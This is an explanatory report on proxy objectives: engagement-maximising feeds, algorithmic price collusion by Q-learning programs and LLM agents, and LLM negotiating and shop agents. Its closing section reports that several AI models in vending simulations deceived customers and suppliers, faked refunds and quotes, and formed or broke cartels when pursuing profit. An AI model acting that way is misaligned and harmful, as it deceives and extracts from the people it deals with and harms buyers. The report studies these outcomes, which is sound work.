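Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, engagement always peaks at the point where the user gains nothing. Just beyond that point, she quits. The platform would see engagement grow steadily and then suddenly collapse, with no warning in the length of her visits.

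More gripping content can also be better. Suppose the value of the first item starts at 2 and rises by 0.4 for every 0.1 of moreishness (p). As p goes from 0 to 0.5, welfare and the number of items viewed both rise from 1 to 2. Beyond 0.5 welfare falls, but engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.81, where she views 5.2 items and gains nothing. The platform cannot tell from visit lengths alone whether p is above or below 0.5, the level that is best for her. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed on her behalf would have the same difficulty if it had data only on her behaviour.

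The model generously assumes that the user correctly predicts how long she will stay on the app. If she underestimated this, she might keep returning to an app that left her worse off, and return visits would be even weaker evidence of whether the app benefits her. The model also leaves out habit, so what she watched yesterday has no effect on how moreish today's items are.

### Rare tastes and slow departures

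Engagement can also be a poor proxy when users have no impulsive self. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model an app that shows two items at each visit, and the user picks the better one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 on average to every user. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few users and less than nothing to the rest. For example, 1 user in 1,000 might value them at 999 and the others at −1, for an average of zero. The app can find out which users value niche items only by showing those items and observing what people pick.

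Engagement here means picking any item, whether it is worth 1 or 999. Users shown two popular items pick one 84 per cent of the time, so finding a niche fan can raise her engagement by at most 16 percentage points. Replacing one of the popular items with a niche item lowers everyone else's engagement to 76 per cent. If fans are rare enough, the app maximises engagement by never showing niche items, and so never finds the fans.

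Besbes and colleagues compare the popular-only policy with one that shows one item of each type until the user's choices suggest that she isn't a fan. Their results are for the limit in which fans become extremely rare. If the platform values the next visit at 0.99 of the present one, users' average utility is 53.4 per cent higher than under the popular-only policy, and engagement is 0.12 per cent lower. If the platform values only the present visit, utility is 29.3 per cent higher and engagement 10.6 per cent lower. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the more the platform values the future, the less it loses by treating users well.

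But the 53.4 per cent is an average, and all of the gain goes to the few fans. Everyone else has a slightly worse choice until the app works out their tastes. The result therefore depends on adding up utility across people, and on rare tastes being very intense. In simulations with a different spread of tastes, Besbes and colleagues found that engagement and utility conflicted only when users who like niche items were rare enough.

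A firm can also choose a sound target but measure it too early. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a platform that people continually join and leave. Badly served users leave sooner, so well-served users accumulate. In one example, three-quarters of current users belong to a group that gets recommendations of quality 0.75, and the rest get recommendations of quality 0.25. A new algorithm changes the quality for the two groups to about 0.70 and 0.44, respectively.

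Ma's formulas imply that a short A/B test of this algorithm would look like a success. Average quality rises from 0.625 to 0.637, and the share of users leaving in each period falls from 14.1 to 13.6 per cent. But well-served users now leave sooner than before, and over time they become a smaller share of all users. Average quality eventually settles at 0.611, and the platform has 3.5 per cent fewer users than it started with. The target itself was sound, because in this model average quality and the number of users always move together in the long run.

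### When users and creators respond

In the previous section's game-theoretic models, one user leaving had too little effect to change a platform's rule. But a user can change what a personalised feed shows her by ignoring certain items. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead the user has to look for this to be worthwhile.

The feed in Shirali's model offers tempting items, which hold the user longer, and better items, which she values more. She decides whether to engage with an item, but impulse decides for how long. Refusing a tempting item costs her some enjoyment now and teaches the feed to show better items later. When other users' tastes dominate what the feed shows by default, she will refuse only if her planning horizon, counted in recommendations, is longer than:

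value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

If the better item is worth 10 to a user and the tempting one 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead to have a reason to decline the tempting one. If the tempting item is worth 9.5, she has to look more than 20 ahead, although she then has less to gain from steering the feed. A user who doesn't look that far ahead accepts every tempting item, and the feed keeps recommending them.

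A button for signalling disinterest makes it easier for a user to steer her feed, even if pressing it takes some effort. Suppose the tempting item is worth 8 and holds her attention twice as long as the better one, and pressing the button lowers her utility by 1. The threshold falls from 5 to 3.5, because she no longer has to refuse every tempting item to make her preference clear. Shirali assumes that users know what items are worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about their strategies, so steering a real feed is probably harder than in this example.

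Creators also respond to the target. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who compete for engagement by investing in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. In equilibrium, posts with more tricks also tend to be of higher quality, and the same correlation appears in a Twitter dataset. Even so, ranking by engagement in the model can leave users worse off than recommending posts at random.

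Immorlica and colleagues find that making tricks harder for creators to use can lower the average quality of what users consume. A likely reason is that tricks put users off, so creators who use them have to offer better content. They also find that ranking by engagement produces less engagement than ranking by quality once creators have adjusted. An experiment that ended before creators adjusted might therefore make the wrong ranking formula look better.

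Even users' tastes may change in response to a feed. Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, ran simulations in which recommendations altered what users liked. They compared an ordinary recommender with one that incurred a penalty for shifting tastes, and scored both by three sets of tastes:

| Tastes used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
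|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

If asked afterwards, these users would have favoured the recommender without the penalty, because it had changed the tastes by which they judged it. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether it should be judged by their old tastes or their new ones. People also come to like things by learning about them, and a strict penalty could make a recommender less likely to introduce anyone to something new.

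### Whether a better target is enough

Kleinberg and colleagues see missing information as the main obstacle. If the platform could observe welfare directly, it could maximise it, and the problem would disappear. They suggest that even a little more data could help a platform learn how moreish its content is.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are less optimistic about any fixed target because they assume it will always omit something, so they propose revising it repeatedly. In their feed example, revenue and engagement quality are the right things to target at the start, because they are scarce and raising either by a point reduces diversity or well-being only slightly. Once all four attributes reach 5, the owner should stop or reconsider, before diversity and well-being become the scarce ones. They prove that such revisions raise true value if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world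 only a little between revisions.

This works only if someone checks what users are missing, and a team judged on time spent has little reason to check. The owner could instead make the machine hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the target is a real gain. But that requires a list of those attributes, and an owner with such a list could put some of them in the target.

Adding something desirable to a target can also go badly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that can reach its real goal only occasionally but can stay at a useful intermediate stage indefinitely. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100 points and is possible once every 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for each step spent at the intermediate stage, staying there scores 50 times as much, so the system never goes on to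 the goal. Return visits could be such a stage, because they are useful to users mainly as a route to something else. However, the theorem covers one idealised example, and real targets may rarely have this structure.

The models also differ widely in how much the owner would lose by changing the target. In the two-content example, returning to the content that is better for the user would cut engagement by four-fifths, so a firm that sells advertising would have a strong reason not to. In Besbes and colleagues' model a patient firm loses almost nothing, and in Immorlica and colleagues' model it may even gain engagement. Showing firms their mistake might be enough to change the target if most feeds resemble those two models, but if most resemble the two-content example, someone would have to pay firms or force them to change. The mathematics alone can't show which is more common, because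 that depends on how moreish real content is, how intense rare tastes are, and how creators behave.

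## Simulated markets run by pricing programs

A pricing program rarely has to pursue a proxy for what its owner wants, as a feed does, because its owner wants profit and the program can measure profit. But several such programs, each raising its own owner's profit, may together keep prices above the competitive level, which harms buyers. Economists study this in simulated markets, where they know the exact competitive price and can calculate how much buyers lose.

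### The standard test

Two or more programs set prices at the same moment, see the results, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. They can't communicate except through the prices themselves. Most researchers use a market that Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello set up in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Each seller offers one product, which costs $1 to supply, and a formula gives the share of buyers who choose seller i:

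share = e^((2 − i's price)/0.25) / (1 + the sum of e^((2 − price)/0.25) over all sellers)

The 1 represents the option of buying nothing. The 0.25 reflects how different the products are, and a smaller number would make buyers switch more readily for a small saving. With two sellers and 100 potential buyers, the formula gives these benchmarks:

| | Price | Profit per seller | Buyers' total surplus |
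|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (Nash equilibrium of one round) | $1.47 | $22.3 | $71.5 |
| Monopoly (one owner of both sellers) | $1.92 | $33.7 | $32.7 |

When the price rises from the competitive to the monopoly level, the sellers together gain about $23 and buyers lose about $39. This is extraction relative to the competitive benchmark, and it also reduces total surplus by about $16.

Each seller has an incentive to undercut the other. If its rival charges $1.92, a seller earns the most by charging about $1.66, which gives it $41 and the rival $20. This is the prisoner's dilemma again. Permanent retaliation can sustain the monopoly price if both sellers have a patience of at least 0.39.

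Calvano and colleagues summarise the result of a run with a profit index:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit score is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome. Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so two sellers charging $1.80 score about 0.9, even though their price is only 72 per cent of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The score can fall below zero because prices are below the competitive level, or because they are so far above the monopoly level that buyers have left.

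Researchers usually call a high score "collusion", although competition law generally requires an agreement. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) notes that some writers use "algorithmic collusion" only for programs that learn to avoid competition without being instructed to, which is what these simulations examine.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues tested a method called Q-learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each pair of prices that the two sellers could have charged in the last round, and a column for each price it could charge now. Each entry estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, reuse the method and give the rule for updating an entry:

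new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new row)

Suppose the old estimate for some price is $500. The program charges that price, earns $30, and moves to a row whose best entry is $520. The new estimate is 425 + 0.15 × (30 + 494), or about $504. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time passes. Training ends once the best price in every row has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds.

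The rule doesn't refer to the rival's interests or to keeping prices up, yet the programs ended with prices above the competitive level. When one seller cut its price, the other did too, and both gradually returned to the high price over several rounds. This resembles the temporary punishments in repeated-game theory and suggests that the programs had learned to deter price cuts by punishing them.

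Other economists dispute this reading. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reviews work by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues showing that programs can end up at high prices because they tried too few alternatives. Asker and colleagues found that prices depend heavily on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have earned at other prices. If these critics are right, the profit target alone isn't enough to produce high prices, and a program that learns better might compete even with the same target.

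There were also practical reasons to doubt that Q-learning would raise prices in real markets. Training is slow and expensive, and a rival can exploit the finished program. Language models need no such training and can start setting prices from a paragraph of instructions.

### Sellers run by language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to set both sellers' prices for 300 rounds. Each agent received its own sales and profits and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, along with notes it had written in the previous round. It was not given the demand formula or told that its rival was a program.

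Fish and colleagues ran two versions of the instructions 21 times each. Both versions made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. One repeated the profit goal and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other invited risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

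Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. With the profit prompt they were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly maximum.

The undercutting prompt contains a fact about demand that the profit prompt leaves out, so the gap might have arisen because agents with the profit prompt didn't know it. To check, Fish and colleagues asked those agents whether a lower price than the rival's would usually sell more, and they consistently said yes. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, therefore concludes that the wording changes the agent's strategic frame, meaning which considerations it weighs, rather than what it knows. The agents' notes fit this view: those with the profit prompt wrote more about keeping prices steady, and those with the undercutting prompt wrote more about undercutting and exploring.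 But the prompts differ in several phrases at once, so the experiment can't show which phrase mattered.

To test whether the notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. Prices rose by about 4 cents on average, while the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices was 45 cents. The rise was 6 cents with the undercutting prompt but only 2 cents with the profit prompt, perhaps because those agents were already avoiding price wars. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about 4 cents, and did so more under the profit prompt.

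It is less clear that retaliation kept prices up. When a rival's price was $1 lower in one round, agents given the profit prompt priced about 10 cents lower in the next, on average, compared with 2 cents for those given the undercutting prompt. Agents also tended to stay near their own last price, so a lasting $1 cut would eventually lead a rival to cut by about 20 cents. Under the demand formula, two patient sellers who correctly expected such small responses would settle at about $1.56. The retaliation that Fish and colleagues measured therefore seems too weak to explain near-monopoly profits, unless agents would have reacted more sharply to a large and sudden cut.

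Garra repeated the experiment with a newer and cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices, although the levels were lower than before. With that prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29 per cent with the undercutting prompt. This time agents with the undercutting prompt responded more strongly to the rival's last price, so stronger retaliation can't explain the profit prompt's higher prices in this model. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4.

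### Changing the target or the rival

Keppo and colleagues varied the time horizon in the agents' goal. The instructions set each agent's patience at either 0.95 ("patient" in the table) or 0 ("short-sighted"). The agents ran on a small open model derived from DeepSeek-R1, and each pairing had 10 runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
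| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| Both patient, but one can't see the other's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Both patient, one model less than half the size of the other | $1.78 | 21% |

The top three rows are the most direct evidence here on the effect of a target, because all three use the same model and market. Shortening both horizons removed the whole price increase, as repeated-game theory predicts. Because the cooperating parties are rivals, their patience raises the prices buyers pay.

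In the fourth row, hiding one seller's past prices removed about two-thirds of the increase, which is relevant to rent-setting software that pools data from competing landlords. When the models differed in size, the price was almost the same, but agreement took more than twice as long.

These differences between sellers protected buyers less when Keppo and colleagues switched to GPT-5-mini, with 5 runs per condition. Two patient agents charged $2.31 on average, and a patient agent paired with a short-sighted one still charged $2.00, both above the monopoly price. The demand formula implies that at $2.31 each seller earns only about $1.60 more than under competition, while buyers as a group lose about $60.

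### Telling the agents not to collude

Keppo and colleagues told agents running the same model to avoid collusion, without saying how. Two patient agents given this instruction charged $1.04, well below the competitive price and barely above cost. At that price each seller earns about $2 per 100 potential buyers instead of $22, so few owners would add the instruction voluntarily. It is also unclear whether the instruction restored competition. Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged about $1.05 even without it, although the equilibrium for sellers who care only about the current round is $1.47. The model may undercut too far whenever it isn't keeping prices high.

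*Institutional AI* (2026) found the opposite about instructions. According to Lee's summary, a ban written into the prompt did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did, in tests of three models, including GPT-5 Mini, with 90 runs per condition. The sellers chose quantities of two goods instead of prices, and they had different costs. Such sellers can collude by each withdrawing from one good, and an agent might not recognise that the ban covers this.

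Garra compared a warning with two other measures, using seven runs for each combination of measure and prompt. The warning told agents that someone was monitoring the market. The second measure subtracted expected damages from each seller's profit. The damages grew the longer the seller's price stayed above the competitive level, and agents saw the reduced profit but not the formula. The third measure added a seller that charged random prices centred on $1.47, which lowered the competitive benchmark to $1.38.

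| Measure | Average price, profit prompt | Average price, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | $1.40 |
| Warning | $1.58 | $1.45 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | $1.43 |
| Random extra seller | $1.33 | $1.29 |

Expected damages change the target even though the instructions stay the same, because "maximise profit" now favours a lower price. They removed most of the excess under the profit prompt, and the warning removed a little over half. With seven runs, the difference between the two is uncertain. Adding a seller had the largest effect, but a regulator can't easily do that in a real market. All three measures leave the model unchanged, unlike training it on moral preferences.

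Owners may also make their pricing programs' instructions more collusive without meaning to. Many developers now use one language model to rewrite another's prompts until its results improve. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, did this for two sellers, with profit as the goal and a ban on using the prompt to pass secrets. After three rounds of rewriting, total profit had not changed significantly, but prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit. The final prompt recommended keeping a stable discount relative to the rival and avoiding identical prices, and it also worked in markets with different demand.

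Both sellers shared that prompt, and the optimiser had access to both sellers' records. This setup is more like two rivals buying from one software vendor than two firms improving their prompts separately. Tian's experiment doesn't test separate optimisers, which might lead each seller to undercut the other slightly for more profit.

### Markets with different models

Lee gave four sellers nearly the same profit prompt and varied only which models ran them. The models were the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Lee tested 11 combinations of these models, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price falls to $1.33 and the monopoly price rises to $2.05.

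Lee also reports an index of buyers' surplus, which is 1 at the competitive outcome and 0 at the monopoly outcome. The table gives both indices for six of the combinations.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index | Buyers' surplus index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | $1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | $2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | $1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | $2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
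| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

The written target was the same throughout, but the results ranged from nearly competitive to nearly monopolistic. An owner or regulator who read only the instructions could not have predicted these results.

The two indices also give different results. The four GPT sellers earned profits close to the competitive level, but their buyers did worse than under a monopoly. Prices drifted so high that sellers lost too, so the buyers' loss was waste rather than extraction when measured against the competitive benchmark. In the market with one seller of each model, profits were also close to the competitive level, but buyers kept nearly all of their surplus.

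Claude and Gemini sellers kept prices high without much retaliation. Every Gemini seller opened at $3.00 and every Claude seller at $2.50. Prices fell during the first 30 rounds and then barely changed, although in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs they stayed at $3.00 throughout. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude seller only 18 per cent. Much of what looks like collusion here could come from sellers being slow to move away from a high opening price. High prices sustained that way would be easier to disrupt than those sustained by threats.

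Sellers that undercut gain more from high prices than the sellers that keep them up. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged about 6 cents less on average and scored 0.87 on the profit index, while Gemini scored 0.59. An owner comparing the two would prefer DeepSeek. But if every owner chose it, the market would look like the all-DeepSeek one, where the index is 0.24, so the choice of software can become a prisoner's dilemma.

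### Whether simple markets exaggerate the problem

High prices are easier to sustain in these markets because there are few sellers, costs and demand are usually stable, and nearly everyone sees every price at once. New firms also enter only if the experimenter adds them. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and that they studied only one time horizon.

They answer part of the objection with further runs, in which their results held when demand varied randomly, when products differed in appeal, and when sellers used different pricing agents. Neves and Bussmann also report, in Stanford Computational Antitrust, a two-seller simulation in which language-model agents settled on prices above the competitive level without being instructed to.

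Keppo and colleagues conclude that sustained collusion disappears with five sellers. However, they measured every price against the competitive level for two sellers, and that level falls as more sellers join. The next table gives separate benchmarks for each market, calculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers (all patient) | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above competitive price |
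|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

The three-seller market reached the monopoly price exactly. The five-seller market never settled, so its figure is the average, across runs, of the lowest price in the final round. Even that was 15 per cent above the competitive level. Prices fall once there are more than three sellers, but they stay further above the competitive level than the published comparison suggests.

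Language models may also have read about this market, because many papers use the same costs and demand settings. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that published work on antitrust influences how the agents set prices. They varied the currency units in case these affected the model's responses, and Tian tested markets with different demand settings. Neither step rules out that agents recognise a textbook pricing game and act as the textbook describes.

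Real shops have delivery terms, advertising and customers who don't compare every offer, and no simulation here includes all of these. Field data are needed to show whether the pattern carries over to real markets. For example, Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both local rivals adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

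## What negotiating and shopkeeping agents do with the goals they are given

The pricing programs in the previous section could only set prices. Agents built on language models can also make offers, promises and claims, so an owner can have one bargain with suppliers, as Walmart already does, or run a shop. The owner usually writes a short goal, such as a low price or a high bank balance, and the model works out how to pursue it.

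### Bargaining over a supply contract

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both earn nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The most profitable order equals average demand and creates an expected surplus of about $2,160 if demand is high and $960 if it is low.

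Each agent's instructions include a formula for its payoff:

payoff = profit × patience^(round of agreement − 1)

A profit of $1,000 agreed in the third round is worth $810 to an agent with a patience of 0.9, and $160 to one with a patience of 0.4. Each agent knows both its own patience and the other's. Liang and Xu calculated that fully rational players would agree after 1.25 rounds on average and that, as in Rubinstein's model, the more patient side would get more.

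In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, and their contracts created 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus. But they took about three rounds to agree, and discounting for delay as their instructions specified left 66 per cent of the possible surplus. The real loss from delay could be much smaller, since a round of messages takes seconds.

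How much value the agents created depended mostly on how capable the models were:

| Models | Share of possible surplus created | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Every agent had instructions to reject loss-making offers. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, two older models that don't reason step by step before answering, committed nearly all the breaches. A limit written into a goal protects the owner only if the model can do the arithmetic needed to apply it.

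Capability had much less effect on how the agents divided the surplus than on how much surplus they created. Liang and Xu compared four factors: the buyer's demand, who made the first offer, the two patience figures, and the models' capability tier. Patience accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the buyer's share that these factors explained, and capability for 8 per cent. Capability accounted for 66 per cent of the explained variation in the amount of surplus created, and patience for 7 per cent.

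The four factors together explained only 15 per cent of all variation in the buyer's share, so patience, at 90 per cent of that, explained about 14 per cent of the total. The buyer's share also differed greatly depending on which company made the model, which the calculation leaves out. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer's share averaged 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's.

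Patience also had less effect than theory predicts. When the seller's patience was 0.9 and the buyer's 0.4, rational play would have given the buyer about 13 per cent of the surplus, but buyers got 40 per cent. With the figures reversed, rational play would have given the buyer 91 per cent, but buyers got 71 per cent. All nine models split the surplus more equally than rational play would have, although their instructions contained no term for fairness.

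An owner can give an agent a patience figure that differs from the owner's true patience. For sellers whose true patience was 0.7, entering 0.9 raised the average payoff with seven of the nine models. For buyers whose true patience was 0.9, five models did better with a lower figure, contrary to the theory, possibly because these agents settled sooner. Liang and Xu held the other side's figure fixed, so their results don't show what happens when both owners exaggerate.

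Instructions for commercial negotiating systems usually specify acceptable terms but don't include a number for patience. When Liang and Xu removed that number from their agents' instructions, negotiations lasted 4.0 rounds instead of 3.4. The agents created about as much surplus as before, and Alibaba's models still gave buyers the most.

### Budgets and the people who write the prompts

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had to get the lowest possible price within a budget. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and had to maximise profit.

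The goal was the same at every budget, but discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budgets where buyers bargained best and worst. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer with less than the list price can't buy without a discount. But some agents with budgets above the list price paid more than the list price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller could then use the budget, which the owner had meant as a limit, as a starting point.

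Zhu and colleagues also measured how much buyers and sellers lost by using the weaker agent. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, buyers paid about $1.42 million on average, so the most expensive properties dominate the results. Buyers with a weaker model paid 1 to 2 per cent more than this, and sellers with a weaker model received 7 to 14 per cent less. The sellers' losses are percentages of price, so their profits must have fallen by a larger percentage. If a product costs 80 per cent of its original price to supply, a 14 per cent price cut removes 70 per cent of the profit.

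Weaker models also broke their budgets more often. Qwen2.5-7B did so in about 12 per cent of cases, compared with under 2 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer ones that Liang and Xu tested rarely accepted losing deals.

Other researchers have studied the people who write the instructions. Vaccaro and colleagues ran a competition with 286 prompt writers, whose agents took part in 182,812 negotiations. According to Liang and Xu, Vaccaro and colleagues found that prompt strategy was a central influence on results, along with the warmth of the agents' language. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and varied who wrote the prompts. In Liang and Xu's summary, the agents' results amplified the differences between the writers. People given the same agent would therefore still not negotiate on equal terms.

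### A market for real belongings

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026). Each volunteer's agent then had $100 to spend and bargained without consulting the volunteer.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. Afterwards, the volunteers exchanged their goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

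In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus, the stronger model, made about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, sellers represented by Opus received $2.68 more than those represented by Haiku, and buyers it represented paid $2.45 less. These differences are large given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates are less reliable than the count of deals, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but the agents chose which deals to make.

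Participants hardly noticed the difference between deals made by Opus and those made by Haiku. On a fairness scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance. People who don't notice that they are getting worse deals have no reason to switch to a better agent.

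Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which accounted for almost all of the difference. With 69 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic notes that the result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra's. But Liang and Xu's patience figures also suggest that the numbers in an agent's instructions may matter more than the style.

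### A lenient shopkeeper

Anthropic has also had Claude run a real shop in its office, together with Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents by giving them businesses to run. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop lost money at first, partly because employees persuaded Claude to sell goods below cost.

In the second phase, another Claude agent acted as chief executive. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided whether to grant requests for leniency towards customers. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the number of refunds tripled and the number of store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price instead of part of it. The chief executive approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused.

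The shop did begin to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have happened in spite of the chief executive. Making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote was among the changes that helped most. Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to run the business like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Customers benefited from this, although the models' written goal was profit.

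### Telling an agent to do "whatever it takes"

Newer models have behaved very differently in Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation of a vending machine business. An agent starts with $500 and runs the business for a simulated year, buying stock, setting prices and dealing with complaints. Its instructions are to "do whatever it takes" to maximise the year-end bank balance. The headline score is the average balance over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

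That version has a single agent. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can message, trade with and pay each other. Balances from the two versions aren't comparable, because Arena agents compete for customers, but press reports have mixed them up. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 to "competitive vending machine operation", in which it broke agreements with rivals, although that balance came from the solo version. In the Arena, Opus 5 finished with about $7,000, according to TechFeed.

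The next table compares seven models given the same goal. Much of it comes from two posts by Andon Labs, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), and the rest from press reports of the company's other tests. A dash means these sources give no result.

| Model | Customers and suppliers | Price agreements | Solo balance | Arena result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | False claims to both | Organised a cartel | $8,018 | – |
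| Claude Opus 4.7 | False claims to both | Formed cartels | Above Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Behind GPT-5.5, ahead of Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No deception found | Joined cartels, but less often | Well below Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | False quote to a supplier | Started cartels | Well below Opus 4.7 | Behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | "Clean tactics" | Refused to join | – | Ahead of Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 |
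| Claude Opus 5 | False supplier bids, ignored refund complaints | Broke agreements | $11,182 | Second, about $7,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | Proposed one, then broke it | – | First, about $7,400 |

The description of GPT-5.5's tactics comes from Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), which relayed a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman has a stake in the comparison, although he was citing Andon Labs.

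Some of this conduct would count as extraction even by the most lenient benchmark. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, Opus 4.6 told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. A customer who pays for a faulty product and gets nothing back is worse off than one who never bought it.

Suppliers lost out too. Claude World reports that Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut by claiming to be a loyal customer that bought only from that supplier, while it was also ordering from others. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

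The models differed most clearly on price agreements. In five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never accepted them. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 10 per cent of the time.

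General measures of honesty may not predict how an agent behaves under a goal like this one. According to TechFeed, Anthropic had recently announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

### Whether the conduct pays

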